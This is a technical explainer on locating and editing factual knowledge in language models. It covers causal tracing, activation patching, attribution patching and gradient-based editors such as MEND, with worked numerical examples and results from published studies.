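# Gradient-based methods for locating and editing facts in language models

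## Facts, activations, weights and gradients in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It completes many factual sentences correctly, although nobody entered the facts by hand. Researchers who want to know which part of the network an answer depends on, or to correct an answer that is wrong or out of date, often start from gradients. A gradient is a set of derivatives that give the rate at which a number at the output changes as numbers inside the network change slightly. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate which internal states a factual answer depends on. MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) turns a gradient into a change to the network that replaces the fact. The two methods differentiate with respect to different quantities, which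 are easy to confuse.

The literature usually treats a fact as a triple. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write it as (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object, as in (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). To test whether a model has this fact, they give it a prompt with the subject and relation but not the object, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and check the probability of "Seattle". This narrow definition leaves out logical and numerical knowledge. It also covers only one direction, so Meng and colleagues count "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as a separate association that needs its own edit.

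### The transformer as a grid

The language models discussed here are transformers, which split a prompt into tokens, turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors form a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) work mainly with GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and 28 layers. Their example prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", has nine tokens because "Needle" takes up two, so its grid has 252 cells.

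Each cell holds a running vector, known as the residual stream, and each layer adds two things to it:

running vector after layer *l* = running vector after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The attention block computes its output from the vectors at this token and earlier ones, and it is the only block that moves information between columns. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each token separately. One weight matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function sets many of the resulting numbers to zero or close to it, and a second matrix projects the result back to the original size. The model computes its prediction from the running vector at the last token in the last layer, so attention has to move whatever the model computes about the Space Needle from the subject's columns to the final column.

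All the vectors in the grid are activations, which the model computes for one particular text. The entries of the matrices are weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt and token.

### MLP weights as keys and values

MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed to read them as memories. If one leaves out constant terms and writes the block neuron by neuron, its output for an input *x* is

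MLP(*x*) = Σᵢ f(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

where *k*ᵢ, the key, comes from the first matrix and *v*ᵢ, the value, from the second. The better the input matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the block adds to the running vector. So far this is only algebra. It holds for any network of this shape, whatever the network has learned.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys and values contain in a 16-layer model. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns in the passages. The students found at least one pattern for every key, more often a shared last word in the lower layers and a shared topic in the upper ones. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the real next word of its key's strongest passage in up to 3.5% of cases, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but far too low for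 a lookup table. In the lower ten layers, there was almost no match. A typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it.

The claim that these memories contain facts goes further and remains a hypothesis. In Meng and colleagues' version, the whole pattern of neuron activations for "Space Needle" acts as one key, and the second matrix maps it to a vector that encodes what the model has learned about the Space Needle. The view is still current. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) explains factual recall along these lines, with the caveat that real models spread their features over many neurons.

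Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call the thesis "at best, an oversimplification". They tested grammar with a search procedure that earlier work had used to find "knowledge neurons" for facts. It found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", about as clearly as it had found neurons for capitals. They conclude that MLP weights store patterns of word use, which fall short of knowledge. The role of the MLP may also vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early MLP layers mattered most for recall in GPT and LLaMA models and early attention layers mattered most in Qwen-based ones, though their tests on the Qwen-based models did not all agree.

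### Turning an answer into a number

The forward pass is the computation just described, from prompt to output. It ends with a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. On the Space Needle prompt, Hase and colleagues got a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle", which fell to 0.001 when they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens.

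Computing a gradient requires a single number to differentiate. Training and editing use a loss, normally the negative log-probability of the desired answer, which is about 0.08 for "Seattle" on the intact prompt and 6.9 on the noised one. Work on locating facts often uses the logit difference instead, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, such as "Paris". This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

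The choice of metric affects the results. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Near certainty, log-probability barely changes even when the odds change greatly. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a rise from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log-probability by only 0.01, although the odds grow about ten-thousandfold. The metric can also change where a fact appears to be located. In the GPT-2 XL experiments of *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of the subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

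The backward pass starts from the chosen number and applies the chain rule layer by layer in reverse. A single pass gives the derivative of that number with respect to every activation in the grid and every weight in the model.

### Two kinds of gradient

The last step of a tiny hypothetical model has two neurons, A and B, and two possible answers, Seattle and Paris. Each neuron adds its activation times its weight to the logit difference, which is the Seattle logit minus the Paris logit.

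| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 5 |
| Weight | 4 | 0.2 |
| Contribution (activation × weight) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Gradient with respect to the activation | 4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 0.1 | 5 |

The logit difference is 1.4, which gives Seattle a probability of 0.80. If A's activation rises by 0.01, the difference rises by 0.04, because the weight on A is 4. If A's weight rises by 0.01, the difference rises by only 0.001, because A is barely active. The gradient with respect to a neuron's activation is therefore its weight, and the gradient with respect to its weight is its activation. In this example, the two gradients rank the neurons in opposite orders. Neither gradient equals a neuron's contribution to the logit difference. B contributes most of the difference but has a much smaller activation gradient than A.

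Suppose the desired answer is now Paris. The loss is −log 0.198 = 1.62, and its gradient with respect to the weights is 0.80 times the activations, or (0.08, 4.01). One step against this gradient, with a step size of 0.1, changes the weights from (4, 0.2) to (3.99, −0.20) and the logit difference from 1.4 to −0.61. Paris now has a probability of 0.65. Almost all of the change was in B. Ordinary fine-tuning repeats steps like this one, whereas MEND first uses a trained network to transform the gradient.

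The same holds for a full weight matrix *W* that turns an input vector *u* into an output *Wu*. If δ is the gradient with respect to the output, the gradient with respect to the input is *W*ᵀδ, and the gradient with respect to the matrix is δ*u*ᵀ, the product of a column vector and a row vector. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) bases its method, MEND, on the second formula. An activation gradient belongs to one cell of the grid, but a weight gradient is the sum of δ*u*ᵀ over all the tokens, because the same matrix is used in every column.

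*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) explains that each step of gradient descent adds an input multiplied by an error signal to a linear layer's weight matrix. One can therefore rewrite any linear layer trained this way as a key-value store, with the inputs as keys and the error signals as values. This is true whatever the layer was trained on, so it does not show whether the store contains facts.

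### Three meanings of "where"

Locating a fact can mean locating it in the activations, by finding the cells of the grid where, on this prompt, the running vector carries the information that the answer is Seattle. One way to find these cells is causal tracing, which corrupts the subject and then restores activations one site at a time.

It can also be a question about which weight matrices produced that information from the subject's name. The two questions can have different answers because each layer only adds to the running vector. Whatever an MLP block writes at layer 6 is still there at layer 12 unless another block has cancelled it, so a cell can carry the answer even if its own layer's weights contributed nothing.

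Someone who wants to edit the model needs to know which weights are best to change so that the answer becomes Paris. These need not be the weights that produced Seattle, since a block elsewhere could in principle write a vector that overrides it. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well. If so, there is no particular reason to edit the layer that happens to hold it rather than another. Hase and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

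### Judging an edit

Suppose someone edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, set out the usual criteria:

- **Reliability**: the prompt used for the edit, "The Space Needle is in downtown", now yields Paris.
- **Generality**: rewordings such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of" yield Paris too.
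- **Locality**: everything else stays as it was. Pike Place Market is still in Seattle, and Messi's club has not changed.

Other papers call reliability, generality and locality "efficacy", "paraphrase" and "specificity". Achieving all three together is difficult. A model that answers "Paris" to every question is perfectly reliable and general, and an unedited model is perfectly local. Generality here covers only rewordings of the edited fact, not its consequences, such as visitors to the Space Needle now paying in euros.

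Most of the test cases come from two datasets. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is a question-answering dataset that researchers adapted for editing. One of its records contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer 1958, a rewording of the question, and a locality question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended, drawn at random from the rest of the data.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because they thought such tests were too easy. Its 21,919 records use false statements to which the model assigns low probability before the edit, so an editing method gets no credit for an answer the model already favoured. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, which have the same relation and true object as the edited subject. For example, the model should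 still place the headquarters of the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society in Ankara.

The two-neuron model shows why neighbouring prompts are a harder test of an edit than random ones. After the edit, the logit difference on any other prompt shifts in proportion to the inner product of its activations with those of the edited prompt. For a neighbour of the Space Needle with activations (0.1, 4), the difference goes from 1.2 to −0.41, so the model's answer changes to Paris as well. For a prompt with activations (2, 0), which does not use neuron B, it goes from 8 to 7.98. Most random questions are like the second prompt. Mitchell and colleagues had the same problem with MEND, which they had trained on random locality examples. When they corrected a model's answer about the president of Mexico, the model began to give the new name for the vice president too.

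Testing an edited model on random questions may not reveal damage to neighbouring facts, as Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL show. After plain fine-tuning, accuracy on zsRE's random, unrelated questions fell from 24.2% to 23.2%, while the share of CounterFact's neighbour prompts on which the model still preferred the true object fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. These results are not strictly comparable, because the two tests measure different things and the zsRE edits install true answers. But all seven editors that Meng and colleagues ran on zsRE scored within two points of one another on its random questions, so that test was hardly useful for distinguishing careful edits from damaging ones.

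## Measuring causal effect: activation patching and causal tracing

Activation patching tests whether the answer "Seattle" depends on a particular activation by replacing it with the activation that the same model computed at the same site during another run, then checking whether the answer changes. This replacement changes only what differs between the two runs. Setting the activation to zero is simpler, but it removes everything the vector carries, including that the text is in English and that the next word should be a place. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore recommends copying rather than zeroing in most situations.

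### Three runs on one prompt

Causal tracing is the form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues used to locate facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as it stands, and the experimenter saves every activation in the grid.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. The model still has the words "is in downtown" but can no longer identify the building, so "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
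3. The restoration run starts from the same noisy vectors. At one token and one layer, the experimenter overwrites the running vector with its saved clean version, and the remaining layers compute from there as usual.

Let P be the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, P\* its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(h) its probability in the corrupted run with the clean activation h restored. Then

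total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect of h = P\*(h) − P\*

Hase and colleagues got probabilities of 0.923 and 0.001 from GPT-J on a similar Space Needle prompt, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.40 (an invented number), that vector's indirect effect would be 0.399.

The indirect effects of all the cells do not add up to the total effect. The running vector at layer 15 contains nearly everything it contained at layer 14, so the effects of neighbouring cells largely reflect the same information. Restoring only the last vector at the last token recovers the whole prediction, because the model computes its answer from that vector.

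### The 2022 results for GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) completed correctly. They repeated each corruption with ten draws of noise. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring a single vector had a large effect in two regions of the grid: the last token of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, and the last token of the subject in the middle layers. In the second region, the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, almost half of the total effect. (The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% there, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.) The peak's location varied between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best vector at the subject's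 last token separately for each prompt, the average probability rose to 19.5%, although some of that gain comes from picking a maximum.

They then restored the outputs of the MLP blocks and the attention blocks separately. Restoring a single block had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention had a larger effect. These results led them to view middle-layer MLPs as memories for facts, with attention in higher layers copying the result to the end of the prompt.

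Restoring a clean vector in a low or middle layer could recover the correct answer because the vector already contains the city, or because it contains only a clean version of the name, which later MLP blocks turn into the city. To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues recorded each MLP block's output at the subject's last token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean vector as before, but replaced the later MLP blocks' outputs at that token with the recorded ones.

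With the MLPs frozen, vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors in higher layers kept most of theirs. So the low-layer vectors depend on later MLP computation, which is already complete by the higher layers. Freezing the attention blocks did not produce this pattern. These freezing results are better evidence for the MLPs' role than the heat maps alone, since they concern what the blocks compute and not just where clean information is present. However, freezing a block does not entirely remove its influence, because the block still writes what it computed from the noisy name. This may push the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing support for the right one.

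### How the set-up changes the result

One can corrupt a prompt by swapping its subject for another, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across window sizes (the number of layers restored at once), the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

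A possible explanation is that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs on real text. The study found some evidence for this in a different task, indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block), called "name movers", copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, they put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the heads that normally influence where they attend recovered the logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. This does not invalidate the noise results, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak. Weaker noise does not solve the problem, because Meng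 and colleagues found that at a third of their usual noise strength, the total effect was too small to divide among sites.

Swapping is also limited, because it can only find components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds components that handle the landmark's identity, but misses those that make the answer a city, because both prompts need them. To find the components that select the attribute, one would change "in the city of" to "in the country of".

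The choice of output measure greatly affects the results at the subject's last token. Under noise, the MLP effects at that token added up to 1.74 times those at the middle subject tokens when the study measured probability, but 0.77 times when it measured the logit difference. With swapped names, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22. Probability also hides components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced that answer's probability to 3%, no patch can lower it by more than three percentage points. The logit difference can make a harmful patch look like an improvement, since a patch that damages the model indiscriminately may lower the wrong answer's logit.

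Restoring several layers together also produces a higher peak effect than summing the effects of restoring each layer alone. In the same study, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of three, five and ten layers. A window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, or the layers may do something together that none does alone. Either way, Meng and colleagues' 6.6 points are the effect of restoring a block of ten layers and can't be attributed to any one of them.

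### Restoring and destroying information

Causal tracing restores clean activations in a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to bring back the answer. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run instead tests whether the clean activations they replace are necessary for the answer.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* uses logic gates to illustrate the difference between restoring a component and destroying it. Suppose the model needs both A and B to produce the answer. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but destroying either one breaks the answer. If either A or B is enough, restoring either one brings the answer back, but destroying A alone does nothing, because B still works.

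Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the exact relation between the two measurements:

effect of destroying = effect of restoring + interaction

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is in its clean or its corrupted state. For one name mover head in GPT-2 small, the effect of restoring the head was 2.575 and the interaction was −2.281, so the effect of destroying it was only 0.294. The head ranks first of 144 on one measure and twelfth on the other.

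The interaction is zero if everything downstream responds linearly, and small if the two prompts produce similar activations. When the prompts differed only in a singular or plural word, the two rankings of attention heads in GPT-2 small were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.996). On indirect object identification with all the names replaced, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did not test factual recall, but heavy noise on the subject is a large change, so I would not expect a causal trace to match the results of destroying the same activations.

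### Later models

In newer traces, early attention has a larger role than it had in GPT-2 XL. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, traced Qwen2.5-7B over 1,000 prompts with the same kind of noise, measuring both probability and logit difference. MLP effects were again strong in the middle layers at the subject's last token. Attention effects peaked in roughly layers 1 to 5, at the middle and last subject tokens, then fell quickly. Meng and colleagues had seen a hint of this in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

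The trace does not establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that early attention stores facts alongside the MLPs. A name like "Space Needle" takes up several tokens, and the model has to combine them before it can look up a fact. Restoring early attention would therefore help recover the correct answer even if early attention only assembled the name.

Choe and colleagues tested 17 models on 100 facts each. In the Qwen-based models, they removed early attention in two ways and got conflicting results. Freezing the attention layers where the effect of restoring was most concentrated removed only 8% of that effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, while freezing the corresponding MLP layers removed 84%. But when they set the attention outputs to zero across five layers at a time, far fewer plausible answers remained among the model's top 50 tokens. Choe and colleagues suggest that when one route through attention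 is blocked, information can take another. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the early MLP site in all four models it traced, and treats early attention in Qwen as secondary.

### Redundant retrieval

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for sets of layers that are enough to retrieve a fact. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly.

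For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the vectors at the name need no further processing. They copied the vectors from one layer into all higher layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, this worked from layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen. Next they searched for layers to skip. The layers they kept processed Merkel's name, each taking its input from the last one kept, while the skipped layers received activations from a run about Bill Gates. At each step, the search skipped as many layers as it could with the model still answering "German".

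The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding as a step. About a third of the LLaMA paths and 79% of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into higher layers, they found a different path for the same fact in 80.1% of cases in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much later, around layers 14 and 18. In about a third of prompts, the early part of one path worked when joined to the late part of the other.

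The search was greedy, so it may have missed some paths. The depth of the alternative paths also depended on the method, as they ended three to four layers later without the Bill Gates activations. The study shows that other layers can retrieve the fact, but Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models use these paths when nobody intervenes.

Testing one site at a time can mislead. If two paths can each supply "Seattle", destroying either one leaves the answer intact, so both look unimportant. Restoring either one brings the answer back, so each looks like the place where recall happens. If a path needs several layers in sequence, restoring the output of only one may do little, because the others are still processing a corrupted name.

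Backup components often compensate only partly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites a finding that they make up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so the original component would appear to have about 30% of its real effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this by removing the main components first, then testing which of the remaining ones have become important.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why more single-site tests may not identify the mechanism. If site A feeds into site B, patching A also changes B, but patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither experiment shows what B would contribute if A changed and B did not respond, so quite different mechanisms can fit all the single-site data. Telling them apart requires patching A and B together. The interaction can be small, however. For one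 pair of connected attention heads in the indirect object circuit, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size.

### What a positive result shows

Suppose restoring the running vector at layer 15 of the subject's last token raises the probability of "Seattle". This shows that, on this prompt and with this corruption, the clean vector carries information that the corrupted one lacks, and that the rest of the model can use that information to make the right answer more likely. It does not show that no other vector would work, that the clean run depends on this one, or that the vector directly encodes the word "Seattle".

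Causal tracing does not show which weights store the fact. All three runs use the same weights, and restoring the vector at layer 15 also restores what every earlier layer contributed to it. Freezing the MLPs identifies a group of blocks whose computation matters, but a block can matter because it amplifies or combines signals from elsewhere, not because it stores the fact.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, make this objection and test weights directly. They take a base model and a version further trained to follow instructions, then copy one component's weights from the further-trained model into the base model while keeping the input fixed. The likely sources of the new ability were in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers mostly gathered and routed the signal. A similar test for a fact would need two models, only one of which has learned it.

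### The cost of a full trace

Every site needs its own forward pass. For the nine-token Space Needle prompt in GPT-J, a full trace takes 252 restoration runs, one for each cell of the grid. Ten draws of noise raise that to about 2,500 runs, and 1,000 prompts of this length would take about 2.5 million. Tracing the MLP and attention outputs separately triples the number. Testing every pair of cells, which redundancy would seem to require, would take 31,626 runs for a single prompt and a single draw of noise. Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of every patch from one gradient.

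## Attribution patching: estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching estimates the result of a restoration run without carrying it out, by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient at that site. Nanda introduced the method under this name in *Attribution Patching*, having started it as a project at Anthropic in early 2022. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trace the formula to earlier work on pruning, where similar estimates helped decide which parts of a network could be removed.

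### Deriving the estimate

Take one prompt, one corruption and one site in the grid. Let *f*(*h*) be the logit difference that the corrupted run gives when the experimenter overwrites the activation at that site with *h* and the later layers recompute. Restoring the clean activation then has the effect

effect = *f*(clean activation) − *f*(corrupted activation)

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a straight line with the function's slope at that point. Around the corrupted activation, it gives

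*f*(clean activation) ≈ *f*(corrupted activation) + (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient at the corrupted run

and therefore

effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient at the corrupted run

The bracket is the patch difference. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The expansion drops the squared and higher-order terms in the patch difference, so the estimate is exact only if the logit difference changes linearly from the corrupted activation to the clean one.

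Suppose the activation at a site has just two entries, the gradient is (2.0, 0.4) and the patch difference is (0.5, −1.0). The estimate is

2.0 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1.0) = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6

Restoring the clean activation raises the first entry by 0.5, which adds 1.0 to the logit difference. It also lowers the second entry by 1.0, which takes away 0.4. Changing either vector changes the answer:

| Gradient | Patch difference | Estimate |
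|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 0.4) | (0.5, −1.0) | 0.6 |
| (2.0, 0.4) | (−0.5, 1.0) | −0.6 |
| (2.0, 0.4) | (0.2, −1.0) | 0 |
| (0.4, 2.0) | (0.5, −1.0) | −1.8 |

The estimate depends on both the gradient and the patch difference. With the same gradient, it can be positive, negative or zero. With the same patch difference, it can change sign and triple in size, even though the two gradients in the table have the same length. The gradient measures how fast the output would change as the activation moves, and the patch difference measures how far and in which direction the activation moves. At any token before the subject, for example, the clean and corrupted activations are identical because the model processes text from left to right, so the estimate is exactly zero, however large the gradient.

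### The algorithm

For one pair of prompts, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activation at every site.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save those activations too.
3. Run a backward pass from the logit difference of the corrupted run and save the gradient with respect to every activation.
4. At each site, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one and take the dot product with the gradient.

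One backward pass is enough because every restoration run starts from the same corrupted run, and a backward pass through that run gives the slope of the straight-line approximation at every site. The gradient at a site accounts for every path from there to the output, including paths through later attention and MLP blocks, which a restoration run also recomputes.

Causal tracing uses several draws of noise, and each draw gives its own corrupted run with its own gradient. The estimated indirect effect is the average, over the draws, of

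(clean activation − noisy activation) · gradient in that noisy run

The multiplication has to come before the averaging, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so ten draws take the equivalent of 31 forward passes, one for the clean run and three for each draw. These replace the roughly 2,500 restoration runs of the full Space Needle trace and also cover the MLP and attention outputs.

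The approximation works poorly with some of the original settings of causal tracing, especially the use of probability as the output measure. In the noised Space Needle run, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.001. At that point, the gradient of this probability with respect to the "Seattle" logit is only about 0.001. Suppose a restored vector raises this logit by 6.5 and leaves the others alone. The true probability rises to about 0.40, but the linear approximation gives an increase of only 0.0065. The logit difference avoids this problem because it rises by 6.5 in both calculations. Nanda also advises against using probability in ordinary patching, and guesses that its use is why Meng and colleagues had to restore ten layers at a time to see clear effects.

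The noise is another difficulty. Nanda warns that the corrupted run has to be sensible because it supplies the gradient. A prompt about the Colosseum meets that condition more easily than a heavily noised Space Needle prompt. The clean activations can come from almost anywhere, since they enter only through the patch difference.

### Estimates for the opposite patch

Many papers estimate the effect of copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. They take the gradient at the clean run and multiply it by the corrupted activation minus the clean one. A site that supports the right answer then gets a negative estimate, although papers often report only absolute values. In a linear model, copying the clean activation into the corrupted run would give the same number with the opposite sign.

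In other cases, the estimates for restoring and destroying an activation can disagree completely and both be right. Suppose the logit difference is the product of two activations, A and B, which are both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. The gradient with respect to A is B, so the estimate is 0 for restoring A in the corrupted run and −1 for destroying it in the clean run. Both are correct because the model needs both activations. When two sets of published estimates conflict, it may therefore be because they approximate different experiments, rather than because either is inaccurate.

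Patching in the opposite direction, from the noisy runs into the clean run, takes less compute. All the noise draws share one clean run and therefore one gradient, so a single backward pass is enough, and one can average the noisy activations before taking the dot product. However, the result estimates whether the clean activation is necessary, whereas causal tracing tests whether it is sufficient.

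Attribution patching also doesn't work with KL divergence, a popular measure of how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this divergence is zero at the clean run. It can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero, and so is every estimate.

The replacement activation doesn't have to come from a second prompt. If it is zero, the estimated drop in the logit difference is the activation times its gradient. For neurons A and B in the two-neuron model, that gives 0.4 and 1.0, which are exactly their contributions. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) used average activations as replacements and estimated the effects for 1,600 attention heads from one backward pass. The study also measured the effects of 56 selected heads exactly, and the median correlation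 between estimated and exact effects was 0.72.

### How much it saves

Nanda's example is GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each. On a prompt of 100 tokens, testing every head at every position takes

48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 forward passes

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes. This is 30,000 times less compute than naive patching. Nanda calls such comparisons somewhat unfair, because nobody has to patch so naively. One could patch each head at all positions together, then patch positions separately only for the heads that matter.

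Attribution patching saves more computation as the number of sites grows. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each MLP block, so testing each one at each of the 100 positions would take 30.7 million forward passes, while attribution patching still takes the equivalent of four. For Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron sites on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Running a real patch for every site is infeasible at that scale, but the 252 runs for the running vectors of the Space Needle prompt are easily manageable.

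### Adding up estimates

The estimate is linear in the patch difference, so if one splits the difference into parts, the estimate splits with it:

(*d*₁ + *d*₂) · *g* = *d*₁ · *g* + *d*₂ · *g*

The estimate for a head at all positions is therefore the sum of its estimates at each position. An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' contributions, so the block's estimate is the sum of its heads' estimates. The same holds for an MLP block and its neurons.

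The estimates for the running vectors can be checked without running the model again. Restoring every token's vector at one layer makes the rest of the run identical to the clean run, so the joint effect equals the total effect. In a linear model, the estimates for all the tokens at that layer would therefore add up to the total effect, which the two forward passes have already measured. A large gap between the sum and the total effect shows that the straight-line approximation has failed somewhere, but a small gap is less informative because errors with opposite signs can cancel.

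Adding estimates from different layers doesn't give the effect of patching those components together, even when each estimate is exact. Suppose component A, in layer 7, writes 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Component B, in layer 8, reads A's output and writes half of it, and the logit difference is the sum of their outputs. Restoring A raises the logit difference by 1.5, with 1.0 coming directly from A and 0.5 through B. Restoring B alone raises it by 0.5. The two estimates sum to 2.0, but restoring both components raises the logit difference by only 1.5, because the sum counts the 0.5 through B twice.

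One cannot estimate the effect of Meng and colleagues' ten-layer windows by adding up ten single-layer estimates, because the sum would count any effect that passes from one MLP in the window through another more than once. One could prevent this by stopping the gradient from flowing through the other restored blocks, but the simplest way needs a separate backward pass for each token and window, and that pass takes more computation than the restoration run it replaces.

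### Edge attribution patching

The same arithmetic can estimate the effect of a connection between two components. Each component reads the running vector, which is the sum of the token's embedding (its initial vector) and everything that earlier components have written. To patch the connection from A to B, one changes A's contribution to B's input and leaves the inputs of all other components as they were. Nanda's estimate is

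(A's clean output − A's corrupted output) · gradient with respect to B's input

where the gradient includes only effects that pass through B. In the example with layers 7 and 8, the connection from A to B gets 0.5, as does the connection from B to the output. The direct connection from A to the output gets 1.0. A's total of 1.5 is the sum of its two outgoing connections.

Syed and colleagues turned this into a search procedure called edge attribution patching, where "edge" is the graph-theory term for a connection. It needs only one backward pass because B's input is a sum. The derivative with respect to any term of a sum equals the derivative with respect to the sum itself, so the same gradient at B's input can be used for every connection into B. In practice, each component rescales the running vector before using it, and Nanda treats the scaling factor as a constant so that the input can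 still be treated as a sum.

A model has far more connections than components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Each head has three inputs: the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. Including the embeddings and the final output, the model has 32,491 connections, and patching each one would need a separate forward pass. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, edge attribution patching replaces these passes with a small constant number of forward and backward passes.

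### Known circuits and true effects

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Syed and colleagues used edge attribution patching to look for circuits that researchers had already found by hand. They estimated each connection's effect across a set of prompt pairs, averaged the absolute values and kept the connections with the highest scores. For comparison, they ran ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which uses real patches to decide which connections to remove.

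Syed and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. Two of them, indirect object identification and "greater-than", used GPT-2 small. In greater-than, the model completes a range of years with a later year. In the third, a small four-layer model predicts the next argument name in a docstring, the description attached to a Python function. They scored each method by how many of the known circuit's connections it kept when it also kept a given share of the other connections. Edge attribution patching scored highest on indirect object identification and greater-than. ACDC scored highest on docstrings when it used KL divergence as its measure.

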